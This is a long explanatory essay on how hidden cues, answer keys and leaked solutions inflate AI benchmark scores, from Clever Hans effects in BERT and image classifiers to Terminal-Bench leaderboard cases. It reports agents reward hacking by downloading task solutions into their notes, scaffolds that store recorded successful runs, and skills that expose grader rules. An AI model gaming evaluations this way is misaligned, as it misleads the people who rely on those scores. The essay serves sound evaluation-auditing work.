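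For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote items that a strong model got wrong. Models given only the hypothesis did poorly on these items. In the second of three rounds, however, a model trained on the new items scored 43.3% with the premise and hypothesis and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone, so the premise hardly helped it. Its low hypothesis-only score is therefore not evidence that it understood the full question.

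Having a language model write the test does not solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on items written by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

### Turning the cue around

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model receives a claim, a reason and two warrants, unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. Only one warrant fits. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

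BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 77% in its best run on a test of argument comprehension, three percentage points below untrained people. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) treats this result as puzzling because the task requires knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied. When Niven and Kao gave BERT the two warrants it had to choose between, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not". When only one warrant contained it, that warrant was right 61% of the time across the whole data set but only 52% of the time in the test portion, so BERT must have relied on other cues as well.

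Niven and Kao attributed the remaining six points to cues in the claims and reasons. That is rather loose arithmetic, since it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition. Their next experiment is much more convincing. They added a copy of each test item with the claim reversed, so that the other warrant became correct:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is one |
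| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | The same |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google | Rival search engines all send their users to Google |

A model that sees only the warrants picks the same one both times, so it is right once and wrong once and scores exactly 50% overall. BERT, which was given the whole argument, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%. The cue now points to the wrong answer half of the time and the model follows it, as in the facilitated communication tests with the key and the cup.

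Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their result supports this for the BERT they trained, but the training data was full of cues and rewarded the model for using them, so the result does not show what the same model could have learned from better data.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Image classifiers can pick up cues too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of system, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right photographs above the others), at 81.60% and 80.45%.

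Lapuschkin and colleagues then traced each decision back to the pixels. Their method gives every pixel $p$ a share $R_p$ of the classifier's output $f(x)$ for image $x$, so that the shares add up:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

A heat map of the shares shows which parts of the picture supported the answer. The neural network relied on the horse and rider, but the older classifier often relied on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small source tag. The photographs came from the picture-sharing site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. The tags appeared in both the training and the test photographs, so testing on unseen pictures did not expose the problem.

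A heat map only suggests what a classifier uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. The older classifier no longer detected a horse in a horse photograph after they removed the tag, but it did detect one in a picture of a sports car after they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag from the horse photograph barely changed the neural network's output.

The tag cannot explain the whole score, because four-fifths of the horse photographs had none. Many of those came from riding competitions, and the classifier used the hurdles instead. The neural network also relied on such cues. It accepted only square images, so the researchers' software filled out the edges of each photograph. In pictures of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had created this cue themselves, but they missed it when they inspected heat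 maps by eye and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

### An answer key that decides when to stop

By 2023 researchers were asking whether a language model could find and repair its own mistakes. In a typical experiment, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Several papers reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some of these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The software made the model try again until its answer was right, which raised its score even though the model never saw the key.

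Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, for up to two rounds of correction. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in per cent:

| Test | First answer | Key decides when to stop | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |

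A small example shows how much a stopping rule alone can affect a score. Suppose a model answers 100 five-option questions and gets 60 right. It cannot correct itself, and whenever the software asks for another answer, it picks at random from the options it has not tried.

| Round | Wrong answers sent back | Untried options | Newly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | – | – | 60 |
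| 1 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

On average, pure guesswork brings the model to 80 after two rounds and to a perfect score after four. Without the key, the model must choose for itself which answers to change. If it replaces a random fifth of them, it gives up 12 right answers, repairs 2 wrong ones and drops to 50. In general, let $p$ be the share of right answers before a round, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the round repairs and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new score is

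$$p' = p(1-d) + (1-p)\,c$$

The key sets $d$ to zero, so the score cannot fall. It also sends every wrong answer back, which raises $c$ from 0.05 to 0.25 in this example.

The same arithmetic closely fits the CommonSenseQA result. The questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 began at 75.8%. Two rounds of random guessing, with the answer key used to identify wrong answers, would have raised its score to about 87.9%, and it reached 89.7%. Guessing cannot explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. There the model produced correct answers on later attempts but could not distinguish them from wrong ones. In the library task, a scaffold that sends "continue" only when a hidden test has failed likewise signals to the agent that its answer is wrong.

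Huang and colleagues also found a leak in the wording of another experiment, in which the model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. Self-correction had raised coverage from 44% to 67% in the original paper. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

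Huang and colleagues recommend using feedback that would be available in practice, such as the error message a programmer sees after running code. Their finding about models' ability to correct themselves is also becoming outdated, since *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that newer models increasingly can, with consistent gains for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But however good the model is, an evaluator who uses the answer key to decide when to stop a run still cannot tell how much of the gain is the model's own.

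### Methods from the study of animals and infants

Each of these cues went unnoticed until someone suspected it and built a control. Psychologists who study animals and infants routinely build such controls, and in 2025 several researchers urged AI evaluators to do the same. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, did so in a keynote lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she advises evaluators to distrust their tendency to see human traits in machines, test for other explanations of a success, vary the test items, and investigate how a system reaches its answers. She also advises them to distinguish what a system can do from what a particular task lets it display, and to study failures as closely as successes. Mitchell repeated these six principles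 in a 2026 *AI Magazine* article.

The lecture's main example of a good control comes from infant research. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first group disputed this with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential and finds them rare in AI, partly because reviewers at AI conferences look down on replications.

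Mitchell's own group applied the principles to puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. They asked people and leading AI models to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When people drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the colours as numbers, and some of their rules relied on the size of those numbers, which meant nothing in the puzzle. When given pictures instead, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to draw the right grid. *PotARCin* (2026), by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, extends this work with a benchmark that tests each rule in five ways, because producing the right grid is only one way to use a rule.

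*Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, a position paper by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), offers five similar principles. Two of its animal examples are directly relevant to benchmarks. In one, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but control trials showed that they had memorised 17 separate responses and had not learned to match. In the other, pigeons on a similar task memorised responses when there were 24 pictures and switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. Models may similarly memorise answers to a benchmark with a few hundred fixed items.

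Rane and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simple inference: if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. It scored 100% on short questions and 97% on a longer chain of animals in their true order of size. It scored 92% when random strings replaced the animals and 78% when the animals were in reverse order. Knowledge of real animal sizes therefore affected its answers, although it did fairly well without that knowledge. In the last version, GPT-4o had to learn the order of seven unrelated words by choosing between neighbours and being told only "correct" or "incorrect" after each choice. It scored 40%, roughly chance, on pairs it had not seen together. Rane and colleagues interpret this as a lack of general ability, but the unusual format may have hidden an ability the model had, a danger they warn against in their fifth principle.

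Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give equal weight to the danger of underestimating competence. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects until researchers realised that the container used to move the reward was distracting the dogs. Language models do badly at sums with large numbers partly because their software splits the digits into awkward groups. In the published version, Voudouris and colleagues point out that grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve the results. An evaluator who strips down a scaffold to prevent leaks could similarly underestimate a model by removing something it needs to attempt the task.

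The comparison with animals has limits, because a language model, unlike an animal, may have read the test during training, or enough similar questions to piece together an answer. Changed test items must therefore also be unlike anything the model has read. Rane and colleagues acknowledge a broader objection, that systems so dependent on language and huge amounts of data are too different from animals for the comparison to help. They reply that the same methods already work across very different species, though they concede that the results may be less interesting than they hope.

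The Clever Hans analogy fits agents even less well. Hans's questioner could only signal when to stop tapping, but a prompt can contain the whole solution. A dog can work out of its handler's sight, as Rico did, but every agent test needs a scaffold, so evaluators have to replace parts of it instead of removing it. Evaluators do have an advantage over Pfungst, whose horse remembered earlier sessions, because they can start the same model afresh hundreds of times and change a single sentence in its prompt.

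## Test knowledge in task texts, examples, rules and tool descriptions

Auditors have found test knowledge in the bug reports, hand-written rules, worked examples and skill files of well-known agent benchmarks. Researchers have seldom run the same agent with and without the suspect text, so it is hard to tell how much this raised the scores.

### Fixes written into bug reports

The bug reports in SWE-bench sometimes come with a solution, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix and others may post one in the comments. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined how often this had happened in tasks solved by OpenAI's GPT-4 in the SWE-agent scaffold, which topped the leaderboard at the time. They compared 251 of the agent's successful repairs with the developers' own repairs and with the discussion on GitHub. In 82 cases (33%), the report or its comments had already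 set out the solution. One report on the mathematics library SymPy contained the exact code needed.

The share was also 33% in two subsets of the benchmark, SWE-bench Lite (18 of 54 successes) and SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112). Human annotators had screened Verified, but they were looking for unclear reports and unfair tests.

According to the abstract of *SWE-Bench+*, the agent's success rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97% once the problematic cases are gone. Leaks account for less than half of that drop:

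| What counts as a success | Tasks | Share of all 2,294 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as solved in the results file | 286 | 12.47% |
| Logs confirm that all tests passed | 251 | 10.94% |
| The same, without the 82 leaks | 169 | 7.37% |
| The same, without 78 repairs that passed only because the tests were weak | 91 | 3.97% |

(The paper also gives the final rate as 5.49%, which is what remains after subtracting all 160 suspicious repairs from 286 instead of 251.)

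The leaks therefore added at most 3.6 percentage points to the score, and they added that much only if GPT-4 would have failed all 82 tasks without the suggested fix. Aleithan and colleagues checked only the successes, so a third of the failures may also have contained a suggested fix. In that case, the suggestions may have made little difference. They also counted fixes in the comments, which they say the models receive. A scaffold that gives the model only the report would leak less.

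Aleithan and colleagues then collected newer bug reports that contained no solutions, and the same agent solved only 0.55% of them. The new reports postdate the models' training data, whereas over 94% of the old ones do not, so training contamination may have contributed to the drop. The new bugs may also be harder, so the drop can't be attributed to leaks in the text alone.

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes agents as approaching the ceiling of a harder successor to SWE-bench, but it still lists bug reports that contain the solution among the known flaws of such benchmarks. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is used to show. A developer assigned the same bug would also read the suggested fix, so the task text is realistic by CAISI's standard. The score fairly measures how well an agent handles bug reports as people write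 them, but it overstates how well the agent can diagnose a fault. Benchmarks could measure both by reporting scores separately for tasks that include a suggested fix.

### Rules written for known tasks

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. In 2024 the top agent on its leaderboard was SteP, which divides its instructions into "policies", each a prompt for one kind of job. According to *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), human experts wrote 14 such policies for SteP and tailored them to WebArena. With GPT-4, SteP solved 33.0% of the tasks, compared with 14.9% for WebArena's own agent. On the forum tasks, the figures were 59% and 6%.

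*AI Agents That Matter* criticises these policies for being hardcoded to the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, several tasks require the agent to open a forum user's profile. SteP's instructions tell the model to add `/user/` and the user's name to the site's address, so it does not have to navigate the site to find the profile. This rule removes part of the task, even though it contains no answers, and it would stop working if the site changed its addresses.

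Such rules are especially useful in WebArena because many of its tasks are variations on a template. *SteP* (2023) groups the tasks by intent, with three to five tasks for each, so a policy written for one task can help with several others. The way SteP organises its instructions may also have contributed to the gain, as well as knowledge of the tasks, since an agent in the same experiments with a single long prompt instead of a stack of policies solved 23%.

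SteP's developers did not hide any of this. *AI Agents That Matter* acknowledges that their goal was to build reusable policies for tasks known in advance. The problem was that the leaderboard ranked SteP alongside agents meant to handle unfamiliar websites, and WebArena had no held-out tasks that could have shown the difference. *AI Agents That Matter* predicts that SteP's accuracy would be drastically lower on unseen sites. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it.

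Later papers have treated SteP in different ways. *Agent Workflow Memory* used the best method without human-written knowledge of the sites as its main baseline, and noted SteP's tailored workflows in its comparison. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how web agents cope with unreliable websites, still used SteP as a state-of-the-art agent from the public leaderboard. WebArena now has a revised release, WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as having audited tasks and reference answers and more reliable scoring, while preserving the original setting. Builders can still write rules for specific tasks, because the tasks are public.

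### Test items used as worked examples

TAU-bench tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, a simulated customer asks the agent to book, change or cancel flights, and the agent must follow the airline's rules while updating a database. The benchmark's official code repository included a few-shot agent, which loads worked examples from a file.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by Princeton University researchers, used this agent when it compared nine models on nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the example file contained actual items from the test set. A model could therefore receive a customer's request after reading a worked example of how to handle it.

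The team discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs. They were using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for specified behaviour, to look for shortcuts and unsafe actions. The final scores did not reveal the problem, and Kapoor and colleagues write that without the log analysis they might have published inflated results. They excluded every result from the few-shot agent, which was removed on 8 December 2025, according to the project's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard page.

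Nobody seems to have suspected the file, because it came from the benchmark's own repository. HAL's researchers were independent of the agent's developers and had no reason to favour any model, but they still inherited the leak with the code.

Kapoor and colleagues call the affected accuracy figures meaningless, but they do not say how much the leak raised them. The airline test has 50 tasks, so each task that a model passes only because of the leak adds two percentage points. Calculating the full effect would require knowing how many test tasks the file contained and how the same models performed with examples from outside the test. HAL's current leaderboard scores can't be used for this comparison because they come from different scaffolds. Excluding the results was still right, because the leak would also distort comparisons between models if some were better at copying from an example.

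### Retrieving the problem that the agent is solving

Some scaffolds choose examples automatically. The scaffold keeps a store of solved problems, searches it for those most similar to the current task and adds them to the prompt. In a common method, software turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and picks the stored problem whose vector points in the direction closest to that of the new one:

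$$\hat d = \arg\max_{d \in D} \cos\big(v(q), v(d)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the new task, $D$ is the store and $v$ turns a text into a vector. The cosine has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when the two texts are identical. If the store contains the test item itself, the search will therefore put the item and its solution first, and a better search will find such leaks more reliably.

In the library example, suppose the store contains old tickets, including some about the loan program. A ticket about a leap-year failure in a different program would give the agent general help, but ticket 118, in which a colleague repaired the same due-date line, would give it the answer. Removing ticket 118 by its number may not be enough, because another ticket may describe the same repair in different words.

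HAL's collection includes a scaffold of this general type, which solves programming-contest problems using material retrieved from memory. Retrieval alone is not evidence of a leak. To find a leak, an auditor must check whether the memory store excludes the current problem and close copies of it, then read the retrieved passages in the transcripts. A scaffold that ships with recorded solutions to the test can supply answers without a search.

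An agent can also fill its store during the test. The method in *Agent Workflow Memory* turns earlier attempts into reusable procedures. WebArena offered no separate examples to learn from, so the agent collected its procedures as it worked through the test tasks. No person supplied the answers, and learning from earlier tasks is a useful ability. However, when several tasks share a template, a procedure from one may fit the next almost exactly. The score therefore depends partly on how repetitive the test is, and it may not carry over to more varied tasks.

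### What tool descriptions give away

Every useful tool description contains some knowledge of how to do the job. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) measured how much this text helped GradleFixer, an agent for repairing Android apps that no longer compile. The researchers replaced the tools' names with labels such as `tool_A` and masked keywords in the descriptions.

| What the agent had | Successful repairs |
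|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | 54.3% |
| Command line with written advice on tool use | 58.9% |
| Special tools, names and descriptions masked | 64.9% |
| Special tools, descriptions masked | 63.4% |
| Special tools, names masked | 73.5% |
| Special tools, full text | 74.0% |

Even with their names and descriptions masked, the special tools beat the command line by 10.6 points. Readable names and descriptions added another 9.1 points, nearly all from the descriptions. Most of this help is probably general, since a tool that builds Android apps is useful for any Android app.

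How much the text helps agents varies widely between tests. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), replacing the names of functions and their arguments with meaningless ones lowered performance by about 3% on a dataset where each function had an informative description. Performance fell almost to zero on two other datasets, where the functions and descriptions were more generic.

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways by merging, splitting or renaming tools, or by spreading one action over several calls. A program checked that each version allowed the same actions and led to the same results. Across 11 models and 2,748 tasks, success ranged from 0 to 97% depending on the version. Merging all the tools in a domain lowered success by a median of 19 points, while splitting them did little harm. None of the versions gave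 the model any answers, so a large gain from rewriting a tool is not in itself evidence of a leak.

A sentence in a tool description can also change what an agent does even if it contains no technical information. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool, one with an added claim that more than 100,000 users trusted it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used that copy in 57.9% of cases and the original in 45.0%. The smaller model Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no preference.

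None of these experiments measured the gain from placing part of a test answer in a tool description, and the literature appears to contain no direct measurements of this kind of leak. An experiment on the library task could compare two versions of the description of `run`, one with 31 December as its example date and the other with 15 May. If agents repaired the December fault more often with the first version, the difference would measure the leak.

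Tool descriptions are more likely to leak test knowledge when builders improve them by watching agents use the tools. In *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a method called ToolObserver has OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite poor descriptions based on observed tool use, and the agents then perform better. A new description might explain that a date tool expects the year first, which helps with any task that uses the tool. But if a builder runs such a method on the test tasks themselves, the description may also record which inputs those tasks use.

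The choice of tools can also reveal information, even if every description is harmless. Suppose that a task needs three tools out of a collection of 40. The number of possible sets of three is

$$\binom{40}{3} = 9{,}880$$

If the scaffold offers only the three needed tools, the model doesn't have to choose which tools to use. For the library task, a scaffold that offered only `open_file`, `days_in_month` and `carry_year` would reveal most of the repair. The model would still have to work out the order and the inputs, but it would know from the list that the year matters.

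In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of written solutions to mathematics problems into tools, so the list of needed tools resembles an outline of the solution. They compared this list with one that also included five unneeded tools from the same area of mathematics.

| Model | Only the needed tools | With five unneeded tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
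| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% |

The outline seems to have helped little here. This is unsurprising for GPT-5, which called a tool on only 3.9% of the problems even when it had exactly the right tools. It could solve nearly all of the problems unaided, so a hint could improve little. The results for the two weaker models are more informative, but the list of tools was short even with five extra ones, and many problems can be solved in more than one way.

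Other tests found somewhat larger effects. In *MCPVerse* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus succeeded on 56.6% of tasks when it received only the tool packages that annotators had marked as necessary, and on 52.1% with the standard set. It succeeded on 39.8% when a search chose the packages, but the search could miss a package the task needed, so that gap does not measure the value of a hint. *Live API-Bench* also found that agents chose the right function more often from a shorter list, but its best agent completed only 71% of the tasks even with 90% of the functions removed.

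*OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, suggests that a list of tools may help the model even when none is useful for the task, because the model can use the list to rule out wrong approaches. This is an interpretation of the scores, and the researchers did not isolate the effect.

### Runs with declared help

Some benchmarks deliberately give agents help and report the scores with and without it. Cybench, which Andy Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The agent must exploit a weakness in a program to find a secret string called a flag. It receives only the task in an unguided run, while in a guided run it works through smaller questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the weakness.

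| Model | Tasks solved unguided | Tasks solved guided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 (17.5%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 (12.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 (10.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 (7.5%) | 6 (15.0%) |

A difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so the table supports only the modest conclusion that breaking a problem into steps did not make most tasks solvable for these models, which often could not carry out the steps. A hint helps most when a model can do everything except the part the hint supplies. The newest models solve nearly all of Cybench without guidance, so guidance can no longer add much to their scores.

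In a larger comparison, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 tasks three times each, with and without skills that people had selected. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference material, that an agent can open when it seems relevant. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

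Because a strong agent has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also report the share of the remaining failures that skills removed:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skills}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

With skills, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the scaffold OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%. This gives $g = 0.326$, so skills removed about a third of its failures. The average over all combinations was about a quarter.

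The average gain is limited evidence about skills in general, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks during construction if skills made no measurable difference to them. They also acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from a longer prompt. Length seems unlikely to explain much of it, since the five tasks with the longest skill instructions gained only 0.7 points on average.

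Because a skill could give away the answer to a task, Li and colleagues required skills to apply to a whole class of problems and contributors to write them independently of the benchmark. Skills could not contain task-specific file names, constants, commands or expected outputs. An AI agent checked each submission for such material before human reviewers examined the submission.

### Grading rules inside the skill files

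The SkillsBench checks were for answers, but a skill can also reveal how the grader works. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared the prompts, skills, reference solutions and graders of the SkillsBench tasks. They found three tasks in which the skill supplied something the grader required but the prompt did not mention.

One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate. The result depends on how one projects the Earth's surface onto a map. Zhang and Long calculated it in three ways and obtained 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres. The grader's reference answer uses the projection that gives 3,878, and only answers within 0.01 kilometres of the reference pass. The skill names that projection, but the prompt doesn't mention any. An agent without the skill could therefore fail even if it understood the geography.

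Another task asks for a spreadsheet with formulas. The grader reads only the results saved in the file, and common Python software saves formulas without calculating them. Zhang and Long submitted two versions with the same formulas in all 143 formula cells. The version without saved results passed three of six tests, and the version with them passed all six. The skill tells agents to recalculate the sheet before saving. In the third task, the skill supplies the definition of a flood day, which the prompt leaves out.

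On these three tasks, average scores rose from 5.0% without skills to 79.6% with them. Excluding the three tasks lowers the average gain in Zhang and Long's data from 18.7 to 16.1 points. (The original paper reports a gain of 16.6 points for a different selection of runs.) The 2.6-point drop does not isolate the effect of leakage, because the same skills also contain legitimate advice. To separate the two, one would add the missing requirements to the prompt and rerun the agents. Zhang and Long published new wording for this purpose but did not run the experiment.

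It is also debatable whether this is cheating. Recalculating a spreadsheet before sending it is good practice, and a colleague who opens the file may need the saved results. The main fault is in prompts that omit requirements the grader checks. Still, an agent without the skill loses points for not guessing a convention, so the comparison overstates the expertise the skill provides. Li and colleagues come close to recommending such content when they advise skill authors to include "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer".

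Skills also reached some of the runs that were meant to have none. OpenHands has 48 built-in skills, and the benchmark's maintainers found them listed in four of the six no-skill prompts they examined. In a separate check of 2,333 runs, they flagged 58 for irregular skill loading or for skills reaching the no-skill condition. Skills in the no-skill runs make the measured benefit too small, which is the opposite of the error caused by grading rules in a skill.

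An additional SkillsBench experiment also produced a skill that was an answer key. One session of an agent wrote a skill, and a fresh session used it to attempt the task. These self-written skills usually hurt performance, lowering average success by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills. But in one task, fixing a web page whose layout jumped around, the agent succeeded every time with the self-written skill and scored zero with the human-selected one. The first session had been able to inspect the task's files, and its skill named the faulty components, listed every page element that the grader would check and prescribed the order of repairs. Li and colleagues classify this success as leakage.

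They could do so because they had the text of the skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) similarly requires each skill to serve a class of problems. It compares agents with no skills, agents with skills that a person selected, and agents that had to find skills in a library. But several of its skills belong to outside collaborators, so the paper describes each skill only by its purpose, and readers cannot check whether any of them contains a solution.

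## Answer keys inside leaderboard scaffolds

Developers run Terminal-Bench with their own scaffolds and submit the results to its leaderboard. In 2026 the maintainers reported that agents in three of these entries had worked with solutions or test files. Their statement is undated, but the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a model report from May, already cites it.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers distinguish cheating from reward hacking. They define cheating as a developer altering the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent information about specific tasks. Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task is meant to measure, most often by finding the solution online. Reward hacking therefore includes both grader gaming and solution contamination. If a developer cheats, the maintainers remove the whole submission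 and decide case by case whether the developer may submit again. For reward hacking, they set only the affected attempts to zero.

| Entry | What the maintainers found | Developer's explanation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock Labs (2025) | Changed time limits | Did not know that this was cheating | No score until resubmission |
| OB-1 (2026) | Solutions stored in the agent's program | None in the statement, which notes a public apology | Removal |
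| Pilot, from QuantFlow | Upload of each task's test folder during set-up | Accident while adapting its own testing code | Removal, with an invitation to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | Solutions from the web in the agent's AGENTS.md file | None in the statement | Zero for the affected attempts |

The first OB-1 case involved extra time rather than leaked answers. OpenBlock Labs had allowed 30 minutes for every task, which lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks. Most tasks had a five-minute limit. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the maintainers believed the company had acted in good faith. OB-1 returned to first place a day later with the correct limits.

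Pilot's explanation is plausible. In ordinary use, Pilot takes a ticket, writes the code, runs the project's tests and proposes the change for review, according to a copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms (2026). The tests belong in the agent's working folder for that kind of work, and a developer could easily set up a benchmark the same way. But Terminal-Bench uses the test folder for grading. In the library example, the agent could have read the December test before it wrote the repair. The maintainers do not report whether Pilot's model opened the files or how much the files raised its score.

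ForgeCode's agent begins a job by writing an AGENTS.md file. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution and copied it into that file. This was solution contamination, but the scaffold's routine also kept the answer in the agent's notes for the rest of the run. The leaderboard's maintainers list the case under cheating but applied the lighter penalty for reward hacking. That makes sense if nobody at ForgeCode directed the agent to the solutions, and the maintainers do not allege that anyone did.

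### Forty-eight recorded runs

The OB-1 case is the best documented, thanks to Monk Z, who develops Ante, a competing agent that had topped the leaderboard twice. Monk Z (2026) examined the OB-1 package on 13 March, when OB-1 held first place. The resulting article, *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, is openly mocking, but it quotes code and file listings from an archived copy of the package, and its main finding matches the maintainers' statement.

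The package contained 48 recordings, each of a successful run on one benchmark task, with the prompt, the model's replies, every tool call and every result. The recordings are dated 24 February to 6 March, and the submission appeared on the leaderboard on 7 March. When a task had a recording, the scaffold added a paragraph to the model's instructions with notice that a record of a successful run was available and directions to read the file at the start, use the approach as guidance and adapt it where necessary. The scaffold also lowered the model's reasoning effort from highest to medium.

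One task asks the agent to recover a 23-character password from a deleted file. The recording shows 37 tool calls over about six minutes and includes the recovered password. A model that reads the recording has the password before it searches the disk, so its success is not evidence that it can recover deleted data.

The package also had eight skill files. One explained how to get a script past a filter for web pages and ranked ready-made attacks, which comes close to answering the corresponding benchmark task. Another was a reference guide to Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. Monk Z regards such notes as defensible if the developer discloses them. Disclosure would stop readers from mistaking the score for unaided performance, but the notes would still be specific to particular tasks.

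Neither the maintainers nor Monk Z gives a score for OB-1 without the recordings, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so recordings for 48 of them could add at most 54 percentage points. The actual gain was probably smaller, because every recording came from a successful run. If OB-1 would have solved those tasks half the time without the recordings, they added about 27 points. But some of the recorded runs may also have had help. In one, the model wrote at its third step that it had a reference recording and skill guidance.

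Recordings can turn rare successes into reliable ones. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $k = 10$, this is 97%. A developer who makes ten attempts and keeps a successful one is therefore almost certain to record a pass on a task that the agent would usually fail. The developer uses the grader to pick the right attempt, much as the self-correction experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised used the answer key.

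### Tuning a scaffold on the test

A scaffold can contain knowledge of the test even if nobody has stored a solution in it. Developers improve agents by running them, reading the failures and changing the agent in response. If they use the benchmark's own tasks for this, each change may carry a little information about those tasks.

ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)* describes this kind of work. The company's agent first passed about 25% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It kept asking questions when no user was there to answer, so the developers told it to make reasonable assumptions and proceed. They also renamed the inputs of its editing tool to `old_string` and `new_string`, names that are common in training data. With these changes and separate small tests of tool use, the pass rate reached about 38%. Forcing the agent to maintain a task list raised it to 66%. The developers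 then gave simple jobs to parallel helpers and reserved most of the model's reasoning for the start of a run, which raised the score to 78.4% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had reported 68.5% for that model.

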